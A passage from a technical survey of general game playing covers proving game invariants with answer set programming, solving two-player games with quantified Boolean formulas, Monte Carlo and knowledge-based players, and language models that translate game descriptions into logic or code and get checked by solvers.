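Only two of the four combinations of the two `control` facts satisfy the property. If x alone has the turn, the rules give it to o alone, and vice versa, so there is no answer set. The base case replaces the first line with the ten facts of the initial state and keeps only the constraint `:- one(0)`. Those facts include `control(xplayer)` but not `control(oplayer)`, so this program has no answer set either, which completes the proof.

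The proof does not require computing which positions are reachable. The program's first line allows any subset of tic-tac-toe's 29 facts, which gives more than 500 million "states", although only 5,478 can occur in play. The solver does not check them one at a time, but including the unreachable ones weakens the method.

The claim that no cell ever holds both a cross and a nought is true, but its induction step fails. The program finds a state in which both players have the turn, so both may mark the same blank cell. No match ever reaches this state, but the program does not exclude it. The remedy is to add already proved invariants as constraints. Here, the constraint that exactly one player has the turn removes the counterexample.

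In another counterexample, the program starts from a state where a cell is "blank" and also holds a nought. This state satisfies the claim because the cell has no cross. But x may legally mark a blank cell, and the old nought stays, so the cell then holds both marks. Ruling out this case requires a stronger property, that every cell holds at most one of cross, nought and blank. Together with the invariant about turns, this property passes the induction step, and it implies the original claim. A failed induction step therefore doesn't show whether a property is false or only needs other invariants to prove it.

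Longer sequences of states can also remove false counterexamples. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny game:

```
role(r).   init(f).   legal(r,a) :- true(f).
next(f) :- true(f), not true(g).
next(g) :- true(g).
```

The fact `f` is always true because `g` is never true. But the induction step may start from the unreachable state {f, g}, from which the rules lead to {g}, where `f` is false. In {g} the player has no legal move, although the game isn't over. If the game is already known to be playable, meaning that players always have a legal move until the end, then no reachable state can lead to {g}. A program that covers only one move can't use this to rule out the counterexample. A program that covers two moves must also find a legal move in {g}, and since none exists, it rules out the counterexample. The formula for playability contains no ○, so one can prove it beforehand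 without assuming it.

### How many invariants the method proves

Haufe and colleagues added the method to Fluxplayer, a general player that won the 2006 competition. The program generates candidate invariants from templates and tests whole groups in one call, using the solver to compute what all answer sets have in common. They tested four groups of candidates on each of 19 competition games, with a limit of 100 seconds per group on a 3.16 GHz processor. Of the 76 runs, 68 finished, and 56 of those took less than five seconds.

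These are the results for six of the games. The first column of results counts candidates of the type "each cell has at most one content", and the last counts candidates of the type "once this fact is true (or false), it stays that way".

| Game | One content | Playable | Turn-taking | Permanent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 4 of 4, 0.1 s | proved | proved | 27 of 38, 0.1 s |
| Connect Four | 2 of 3, 0.2 s | not proved | proved | 294 of 492, 0.3 s |
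| Breakthrough | 3 of 3, 0.8 s | proved | proved | 32 of 242, 1.1 s |
| Othello | 3 of 5, 4.8 s | proved | proved | 8 of 250, 3.6 s |
| Quarto | 6 of 7, 12.2 s | not proved | proved | 288 of 582, 28.4 s |
| Checkers | 3 of 8, time out | time out | time out | time out |

Across the 19 games, the prover confirmed 67 of the 134 candidates of the "one content" type. The rest may be false, or true but unproved. Most of the candidates that failed in the last column are false, because pieces move in games like Breakthrough.

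Turn-taking here means that at most one player has more than one legal move. The prover confirmed it for 16 games. It is false from the start in two other games, where players move at the same time, and the prover ran out of time on checkers. The prover confirmed playability for only nine games. The proof fails for Connect Four and Quarto even though nobody ever gets stuck in them. In Quarto, each player picks the piece that the opponent must place, and the induction step can start from a state where a player has to place a piece but nobody has picked one. An invariant that a piece has been picked whenever a player has to place one would rule this out, but none of the templates expresses it. The solver can check such an invariant, but someone has to supply it, as with the invariant J for CrossDot.

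This approach fails on checkers because an ASP solver first replaces variables with all their possible values, which produces too many moves. A triple jump is specified by a piece and four squares, so four kinds of piece on an 8 by 8 board give 67 million combinations. Haufe and colleagues filter out moves that are illegal in every position, but the number left is still too large.

### One player without an opponent

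In a single-player game without chance, a winning sequence of moves is a strategy that guarantees the win. The same time-stamped program can therefore solve the game if it starts from the initial state and the solver searches for an answer set, whereas proving an invariant requires that none exists. Thielscher developed this method in 2009. Under the program's rules, the player must make one legal move per step until the game ends, the game must end within a chosen number of steps, and the player must then have reached the goal, so every answer set is a solution. Zhang and Thielscher later used the same kind of program for their strategy rules.

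A small puzzle has three lights, all off. Button *a* switches the first light, *b* swaps the states of the first and second lights, and *c* swaps those of the second and third. The aim is to turn all three on. The program has no answer set with a limit of five steps, but with six it has two, *abcaba* and *abacba*. The player needs at least six steps because only *a* can turn on another light, so it must be pressed three times, and moving the earlier lights out of the way takes at least two *b*s and one *c*.

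Finding no solution within five steps does not rule out one at six, so one raises the limit until a solution appears or the limit reaches the length of the longest possible match. In their slides for *Solving Two-player Games with QBF Solvers in General Game Playing*, He, Saffidine and Thielscher rate the approach as comparable to forward search.

### Forcing a win with alternating quantifiers

In a two-player game, finding an answer set in which the player wins does not prove that the player can force a win, because the solver also chooses the opponent's moves and can pick ones that help the player. It proves only weak winnability, meaning that some match ends in a win. A forced win requires that the player can still win after every possible reply by the opponent.

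Quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) are propositional formulas in which each variable is bound by ∃ or ∀. For example, ∃a ∀b ∃c ((a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (c ∨ ¬a)) is true, because setting a and c to true satisfies the formula whatever b is. The order of the quantifiers matters, just as the order of moves matters in a game.

Take CrossDot with four boxes and k = 2, where player 1 can win with the second cross. Let aⱼ mean that the first cross goes into box j, bⱼ that player 2's dot goes there, and cⱼ that the second cross does. A naive formula would be

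```
∃ a₁…a₄  ∀ b₁…b₄  ∃ c₁…c₄ :
      exactly one a, one b and one c are true, all for different boxes
    ∧ for some j:  (aⱼ ∧ cⱼ₊₁) ∨ (aⱼ₊₁ ∧ cⱼ)
```

This formula is false, although player 1 can force a win. The ∀ covers every combination of b-values, including those that aren't moves. Player 2 can fill two boxes at once, or none, which makes the first line false.

One remedy, from an early encoding of Connect Four, adds variables that record cheating, so that player 1 wins if the crosses are adjacent or if player 2 has cheated. He and colleagues consider this inefficient. They use a technique from Mayer-Eichberger and Saffidine's *Positional Games and QBF* (2020), which gives the opponent a binary code instead of a move. Two bits u and v are enough for four boxes:

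```
∃ a₁…a₄  ∀ u v  ∃ b₁…b₄ c₁…c₄ :
      exactly one a, one b and one c are true, all for different boxes
    ∧ if u and v are the code of box j and box j is empty, then bⱼ
    ∧ for some j:  (aⱼ ∧ cⱼ₊₁) ∨ (aⱼ₊₁ ∧ cⱼ)
```

Now every setting of the universal variables leads to a legal move. If player 1 opens in box 2, the four cases are:

| u v | Box named | Where the dot goes | Winning reply |
|---|---|---|---|
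| 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 1 | 2, already full | any empty box, say 4 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In the second row, the ∃-variables place the dot, so it goes wherever suits player 1. This is harmless because the other codes cover every legal reply. If player 1 opens in box 1 instead, the code 0 1 puts the dot in box 2 and no pair is possible. That opening fails, but the formula is still true because one good opening is enough.

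If the formula is true, the values of its outermost variables give the player a winning first move, whereas MOCHA only answers "yes". Some QBF solvers can also output the rest of the strategy as functions of the opponent's bits.

### Results by game, depth and solver

He, Saffidine and Thielscher (2024), in *Solving Two-player Games with QBF Solvers in General Game Playing*, automated this translation for every two-player, zero-sum, turn-taking game in GDL. Because GDL treats underivable facts as false and Boolean formulas don't, they first add quantifiers to the time-stamped ASP program, then use an existing tool to convert the result to QBF.

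For a whole game, the formula also needs variables for every fact at every step, and each must be placed in the chain of quantifiers. The simplest choice is to put them all at the innermost ∃. He and colleagues found it better to place each variable as early as its value is settled. For example, whether a move is legal at step 5 depends only on the first four steps, so fixing this early keeps the solver from spending time on illegal moves. For Breakthrough on a 4 by 4 board, the solver Caqe timed out after 1,000 seconds with the simplest placement but took 19 seconds with the early one.

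Simplifying the formula before solving it matters even more. A preprocessor cut the formula for 3 by 4 Breakthrough from 29,957 variables to 1,072, and reduced the solving time of another solver, DepQBF, from 558 seconds to 0.6. But a smaller formula isn't always easier to solve. An earlier translation from a language for board games produced only 2,366 variables for the same game, and both solvers timed out on it.

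He and colleagues raised the number of steps until x, the first player, could force a win or until they had passed the longest match that x could win. The comparison program is a minimax search that stores the positions it has already evaluated. Times are in seconds and include preprocessing:

| Game | Longest possible win for x | Steps checked | DepQBF | Caqe | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
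| Connect Four, 4×4 | 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Connect Four, 5×5 | 25 | 21 | 373 | 138 | 518 |
| Connect Four, 6×6 | 35 | 19 | time out | 598 | time out |
| L-shape on 4×4 | 15 | 7 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Square on 4×4 | 15 | 15 | 204 | 412 | 307 |
| Breakthrough, 3×4 | 19 | 19 | 10 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Breakthrough, 4×4 | 25 | 25 | 160 | 70 | 106 |
| Dots and Boxes, 2×3 | 17 | 17 | time out | 605 | 15 |

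"L-shape" and "Square" are versions of tic-tac-toe in which the winner is the first to fill four cells of that shape. In the L-shape game, x can force a win with its fourth mark, the earliest possible. On the two larger Connect Four boards, the solvers proved only that x has no forced win within 21 and 19 steps, which leaves those games unsolved. Specialised programs can do far more with a single game, and solved the standard 7 by 6 board in 1988. The advantage of the logic solvers is that they needed no information about Connect Four except its rules.

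Neither approach is better on every game. QBF solving does well on Connect Four, while minimax is about forty times faster on Dots and Boxes. He and colleagues don't explain the gap, but a likely reason is that players can reach the same position by drawing lines in many orders, which favours a program that stores positions it has already searched.

The method also extends to games with more than two players if we treat all the others as a single opponent, since a guarantee must hold even if they cooperate against the player. When players move simultaneously, a formula can at least bound what a player can guarantee.

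### From forced wins to other strategic questions

In their 2025 follow-up, He and colleagues generalised the translation to every formula built from ⟨⟨C⟩⟩○, the operator for what a coalition can force in the next state. A forced win within n steps becomes

```
win(p,0)  =  terminal ∧ goal(p,100)
win(p,n)  =  win(p,0) ∨ ⟨⟨p⟩⟩○ win(p,n−1)
```

Here ⟨⟨p⟩⟩○ also requires that the game isn't over. The same language can describe a *threatening move*, one after which the opponent has at most one reply that prevents a forced win within k steps. In tic-tac-toe, opening in a corner is such a move for k = 5, because x can then force a win unless o replies in the centre. To express threatening moves, the game description needs an extra fact that records the last move, as Ruan's translation to ATL did.

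The more general translation is slower. Checking Connect Four on a 5 by 5 board to 21 steps took 219 seconds instead of 138. The translation still beat plain minimax search on almost all the harder games, and its results against minimax with stored positions were again mixed. He and colleagues argue that the solver has an advantage on other formulas. It is unclear how to store and reuse positions when the question isn't simply who wins, whereas a QBF solver learns from its failed attempts whatever the formula means.

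### How playing programs choose moves

Most general game players do not prove anything during a match. Schiffel (2011), in *Knowledge-Based General Game Playing*, divides general game players into those that use knowledge about the game and those that do not.

Players without knowledge rely on Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays thousands of quick matches from the current position to the end, mostly with random moves, and records the average score of each move. To decide which move to try next, a common version called UCT picks the one with the highest value of

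average score + C · √( ln(visits to the position) / visits to the move ).

Suppose C = 40 and the program has tried move A 100 times with an average of 55, and move B ten times with an average of 45. The formula gives A about 64 and B about 72. B scores higher because it has been tried less, so the program tries it again. Cadiaplayer won the competition three times with this method. The number of matches a program can simulate depends on how fast it processes the rules. In *GGP with Advanced Reasoning and Board Knowledge Discovery*, Łańcucki (2014) translated GDL into C++, with a speed gain of between 28% and 7,300% over a Prolog system.

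Knowledge-based players derive an evaluation function from the rules and search with it. Cluneplayer, the winner in 2005, looked for stable features, such as corner pieces in Othello, which never change once placed. Fluxplayer computes the degree to which a position satisfies the goal rules, so positions closer to the goal score higher.

Learning combines both approaches. Łańcucki had a program find useful board patterns by playing against itself, and it won up to 20% more games than a plain UCT player. But this took far more time than a competition allows before a match. DeepMind's 2018 program AlphaZero replaced random play with a neural network that trains on its own games. In 2020, Goldwaser and Thielscher extended it to GDL games as GAZ, which also has to train a network for each new game. In their slides, He and colleagues name GAZ, Fluxplayer and Cadiaplayer as successful players,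 but note that such programs "play well, not solve".

The difference between tree search and QBF solving matters most when a position contains a trap. If a move loses to one of thirty replies and wins against the rest, random replies make it look about 97% safe. Tree search eventually finds the refutation if it has time to sample that reply often enough. A QBF solver rejects the move without sampling, because its formula requires a win against every reply.

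### Where a proof helps a player

Proofs are most useful near the end of a match, where few steps remain. He and colleagues propose using their translation to evaluate endgames, but leave building it into a player to future work. *Symbolic Classification of General Two-Player Games*, by Edelkamp and Kissmann, takes a step towards such a player with a different method. Their algorithm computes the outcome of best play for whole sets of positions at once. When a game is too large for this, they store the results for its final phase and use UCT to estimate the rest.

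Invariants help a general game player choose its search method. Minimax is safe only if players take turns, as the Matching Pennies example showed, and a solver can usually prove turn-taking within a few seconds.

Proofs also help prevent pruning errors. Fluxplayer saves work by detecting symmetries and splitting composite games into independent parts, as Haufe, Michulke and colleagues describe. These shortcuts are safe only if the symmetry or independence actually holds. For example, a program playing a single-player game might wrongly conclude that a branch contains no win and cut off the only solution.

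A proof can also simplify the rules by justifying the merging of several facts into one variable, which sped up MCK on the dice game Meier. He et al. expected a proof of who moves at each step to speed up their solvers, since it halves the number of quantifier blocks, but after preprocessing the formulas were about equally large and hard with or without it.

How much these methods improve play is an open question. Haufe and colleagues measured how long the proofs take but did not test whether a player that uses them wins more matches.

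For game designers the benefit is easier to see. In tic-tac-toe, one might try to end the game on a full board with this rule:

```
terminal :- not true(cell(X,Y,b)), index(X), index(Y).
```

The condition looks like "no cell is blank", but it means "some cell isn't blank", so the game ends after the first move. Trying to prove "if a cell is blank and nobody has a line, the game isn't over" would expose the mistake at once. The organisers of the 2006 competition used a description of Othello with a similar mistake and noticed it only during the event.

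He has since worked on repairing faulty descriptions automatically. The designer states the requirements as formulas, for example that the game ends within n steps, and the program looks for a minimal set of changes that satisfies them. It uses ASP to propose a change and then check it against every line of play. To avoid producing a different game, it may change only the rules for `legal` and `next`, so it could not correct the `terminal` rule above, which a designer would still have to fix by hand.

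## Language models checked by a game solver

All these solvers need rules already written in a formal language, but people usually explain games and argue about moves in ordinary words. A language model can process such text, but it makes mistakes in the arguments. In *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) built LELMA, a system in which a language model generates arguments about a game and a logic program checks them. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, so their error rates describe models of 2024 rather than current ones.

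### Arguing, translating, checking

In LELMA's three games, two players each choose one of two moves at the same time, and the game is over. These are a player's scores, with the lowest score for each move in the last column:

| Game | Move | Other player cooperates | Other player is selfish | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| | Defect | 5 | 1 | 1 |
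| Stag Hunt | Stag | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Hare | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hawk-Dove | Dove | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| | Hawk | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt calls the cooperative move B and the selfish move R, which makes it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer. LELMA then works in a loop:

1. The Reasoner, which is the model under test, picks a move and explains the choice in words.
2. The Translator, another instance of GPT-4o, turns the claims in the explanation into logical queries. Its prompt lists the permitted queries, each with an example and an explanation.
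3. The Solver, a Prolog program, tests each query against the rules of the game.
4. If a query fails, the Reasoner receives a correction in words, such as "payoff 3 is lower than payoff 5", and tries again, up to five attempts in all.

The Solver's rules resemble GDL, with predicates for legal moves and goals, but a state is a history of moves, as in the situation calculus. Both players start with `control` and lose it when they move, so a simultaneous game becomes two moves in either order. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the query

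`game(s0,F), finally(goal(p1,5),F)`

looks for finished plays in which player 1 scores 5. It finds two, which differ only in the order of the moves. In both, player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. Like weak winnability, this shows only that some play ends well, so LELMA needs separate queries for guarantees.

### Checking one guarantee

Suppose that a Reasoner playing Stag Hunt writes, "I choose B because it has the higher guaranteed payoff." The Translator should turn this into `higher_guaranteed_payoff(B,R)`. With `payoff(M1,M2,U1,U2)` for the two moves and the two scores, a definition could read:

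```
guarantees(M,Min) :- findall(U, payoff(M,_,U,_), Us), min_list(Us,Min).
higher_guaranteed_payoff(M1,M2) :- guarantees(M1,G1), guarantees(M2,G2), G1 > G2.
```

The Solver collects the scores 5 and 0 for B, and 3 and 1 for R. The minimums are 0 for B and 1 for R, so the query fails, and the Reasoner receives the result that R has the higher guaranteed payoff. This is a proof because the minimums cover every move the opponent could make, but it applies only to a game with four outcomes.

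The Solver can determine which moves are legal, the payoff of each outcome and what a move guarantees. LELMA has no query for a best reply, but three other queries can check one. To check that R is the best reply to B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Solver confirms that R scores 5 against B, that B scores 3 against B, and that 5 is higher than 3.

All of this depends on the Translator. If the Reasoner writes that B *can* earn the most and the Translator produces the query about guarantees, the Solver correctly rejects a claim the Reasoner never made. Errors can also go undetected. LELMA discards malformed queries and accepts an explanation from which the Translator extracts no query. It replaces unknown constants with variables, which makes a query easier to satisfy because any value may fit. LELMA also has no query for expected payoffs, which Gemini sometimes miscalculated.

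### Results for two models of 2024

Each model played each game 30 times. Three people read every explanation and counted it as sound only if none of them found a mistake about payoffs. Either move was acceptable, and so was misuse of terms like "Nash equilibrium". The table compares the first and last attempts, and also shows how often the models chose the move with the higher guarantee:

| Game | GPT-4o: sound | GPT-4o: safer move | Gemini: sound | Gemini: safer move |
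|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-Dove | 47% → 73% | 100% → 100% | 26% → 35% | 67% → 70% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3% → 70% | 3% → 77% | 17% → 34% | 63% → 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% → 90% | 0% → 67% | 13% → 40% | 20% → 40% |

GPT-4o made good use of the corrections. Gemini often repeated its mistakes or made new ones, and it reached the limit of five attempts in 24 of 90 runs.

The corrections also changed what the models chose. There is a good reason for this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting scores more whatever the other player does. But in Stag Hunt, GPT-4o switched from always choosing Stag to mostly choosing Hare, even though Stag is the better move against a player who also hunts stag. Hare guarantees a higher payoff, but that alone doesn't make it the better choice. Mensfelt and colleagues acknowledge that feedback about guaranteed payoffs may bias a model towards the safer move.

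LELMA's verdict matched the human verdict on 84% of GPT-4o's first explanations and 86% of Gemini's. These figures overstate LELMA's reliability, because most explanations were faulty and LELMA rejected most explanations. Nine of the 24 GPT-4o explanations it accepted at the first attempt were faulty, as were 11 of the 26 it accepted from Gemini. The human verdicts are also uncertain. Agreement among the three readers was only 0.31 for GPT-4o's explanations and 0.59 for Gemini's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

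### Translating the rules as well

Mensfelt and colleagues wrote LELMA's game rules by hand. In a companion paper, *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024), they had GPT-4o write game rules from natural-language descriptions. The prompt contained the general part of the solver and one worked example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Of 110 programs, 108 were valid Prolog on the first attempt. The programs represented the game correctly for all the standard descriptions, 90% of the invented stories with numerical payoffs and 83% of the invented stories without numbers. Most of the errors were wrong payoffs.

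The worked example was essential. Without it, GPT-4o produced rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma under which a player could move twice in a row.

GPT-4o also translated a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, by giving `control` only to that player. Mensfelt and colleagues count the translation as correct, but by their description the only other change was to the payoffs. If so, the first player loses `control` after moving and no rule passes it to the second player, who therefore never has a legal move. Checking playability would expose the fault.

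Their next system, GAMA, described in *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024), automatically checks each program's meaning. It runs the program on all four combinations of moves and compares the scores with the known payoffs, or with the inequalities that define the game if the description has no numbers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both got 86% right when the description had numbers and about two thirds when it didn't. They did worst on Matching Pennies without numbers, at 30% and 34%, perhaps because some descriptions mention who wins but not that the other player loses.

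GAMA also translates strategies. Given tit-for-tat as an example, GPT-4o correctly wrote Prolog rules for five other strategies, such as "choose the best reply to the opponent's last move", in every trial. Claude failed one trial for each of two of these strategies. The test checks only whether an agent's total payoff over four rounds against a single opponent matches a target, so a wrong strategy that scores the same would pass.

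Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, use a language model to translate descriptions of games with hidden information in two stages. The model first works out which positions look alike to a player, then writes the whole game tree for Gambit, a program that computes Nash equilibria. This goes beyond simulated play because Gambit analyzes the complete tree. However, if the model writes the tree incorrectly, the equilibria may not be those of the original game. The trees are also small, with at most 25 decision points according to Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*.

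*Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to write game descriptions in the richer language of Ludii, a system that covers more than 1,000 traditional games.

### Why the model shouldn't apply the rules itself

One could skip the solver and ask a language model to work out each position. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested this with the GDL rules of 35 games, checking the answers against an exact GDL interpreter. The best of the four models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the next state exactly right in 96% of cases. It listed exactly the legal moves in 84% of cases overall, but in only 15% for chess. Its predicted state after five moves was exactly right in 73% of cases.

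That last figure fell to 64% when random strings replaced the names in the rules, and to 52% when unrelated dictionary words did, so the models relied partly on what the names suggested. The description of a game called Farmers lacks two common-sense rules, and the models applied them anyway. A GDL interpreter applies only the rules as written, which is an advantage when the task is to find out what a description allows.

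### Rules as Python code

Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind have a language model write a game's rules once, as a program, and use a search algorithm to play. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a description of the game in words, along with records of five games played at random. It writes Python functions for the legal moves, the next state, the end of the game and the scores. Every recorded step becomes a test, and the model receives error messages from failed tests until all tests pass or its budget runs out. Monte Carlo tree search then plays with 1,000 simulations per move.

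The method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of ten games, four of which were newly invented. In the five games where players see everything, search using the model's code played about as well as search using the true rules. The method struggled with gin rummy, where the code predicted only 75% to 79% of new transitions correctly. It still beat Gemini there, mainly because Gemini played very badly.

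For games with hidden information, the model also writes a function that proposes a full history consistent with what a player has seen. The test replays this history and checks that it produces the same observations. A history that passes is possible, but nothing shows that the function proposes histories in the right proportions, which matters in games like poker, where a player has to know which hands are likely. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), models write parts of the search algorithm, and a similar test checks that the proposed state leaves the player's observations and legal moves unchanged. For games with hidden information, the system works on nothing else until a function passes this test.

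Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write such code without repeated correction. Among other checks, they test playability on 100 random games, whereas Haufe and colleagues prove it by induction for every reachable state. Training raised the model's average score across all checks from 47% to 53%, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. Its score for following the rules of the game rose only from 8.5% to 14.4%, and some of its programs included a comment that reconstructing hidden histories was too difficult. A language model wrote the sample games used to test rule-following. Serapio and colleagues note that these games may be wrong, and they don't regard their checks as complete verification.

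### A missing rule that tests don't notice

Random games rarely reach the positions that good players aim for. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) adds a tie-break to a small war game, awarding the game on material at the move limit. This rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program that omits the rule can pass every sampled test and still lose. A hand-built equivalent of such a program had a win rate of 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for the correct rules.

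If random play triggers a rule with probability r, then N random games all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. The expected damage from such a miss is

danger = cost of the missing rule in play · (1 − r)ᴺ.

Here, missing the rule loses 0.091 per game, and each test game shows the rule with probability r = 0.025. The chance that none of twenty test games shows it is 60%, so the expected loss is about 0.055 per game. With a hundred test games, the chance falls to 8% and the expected loss to 0.007. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that one example is enough to learn the rule. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, models from the GPT-5 family correctly coded the rules they were given but never worked out the omitted one from examples, however many they saw.

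Proving properties of the rules would not reveal the missing tie-break either. Without it, the game still has legal moves until the end and a result, so a solver would find nothing wrong. Finding the omission requires comparing the rules with the intended ones.

Hidden information widens the gap. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon in which a faulty function for inferring hidden states passed all 8,156 checks from random games but lost every match. When he replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a trusted player, four checks failed, exposing the fault. A systematic search for errors also found the fault after 17 positions, although such a search can take exponential time in other games.

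His proofs are about the tests, not the games. If 2,000 random games reveal no error, then with 95% confidence at most 0.15% of random games would reveal one. This bound doesn't apply to skilled play, because a good player may steer every match into the part of the game that contains the error.

### Strategies and guarantees written by models

Language models can also write the strategies. In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (2025), a chatbot wrote rules such as "prefer the middle column" and "block an immediate threat" for a game like Connect Four, one module at a time. The researchers used lost games to improve the rules. When they showed the chatbot one of these games, it couldn't find the weakness in its strategy. After they explained the kind of double threat involved, it wrote a rule to prevent such threats.

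Proving that a strategy works requires checking it against every possible reply. Aruta and colleagues do this for the natural strategies that Qwen3-32B proposes. Their checker removes every coalition move that the proposed strategy doesn't choose, then tests the goal on all remaining paths. They avoid the translation problem by starting from formal models. Five experts built the first models by hand, and controlled changes expanded the collection to 4,211 cases, all small enough to fit into a prompt.

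Someone still has to state the goal to be checked. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) train models to turn sentences into ATL or ATL* formulas for the same checker. In one example, a drone can make sure it eventually gets back to base, "and the rover can too". The correct formula is a conjunction of two separate guarantees, ⟨⟨drone⟩⟩◇(drone at base) ∧ ⟨⟨rover⟩⟩◇(rover at base).

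Other sentences are ambiguous. "The players can bring about a win for x" may mean that each player can do it alone or that they can do it together. In tic-tac-toe, only the second reading is true. In the dataset of 1,100 handwritten examples, a formula for any reading of such a sentence counts as correct.

Small models trained on this dataset translated 84% of the test sentences correctly, against 86% for the best commercial model with a few examples in its prompt. Aruta and colleagues graded the translations with another language model, Llama-3.3-70B. They chose it because it agreed best with human experts, while the strongest commercial models often marked correct translations as wrong, including their own.
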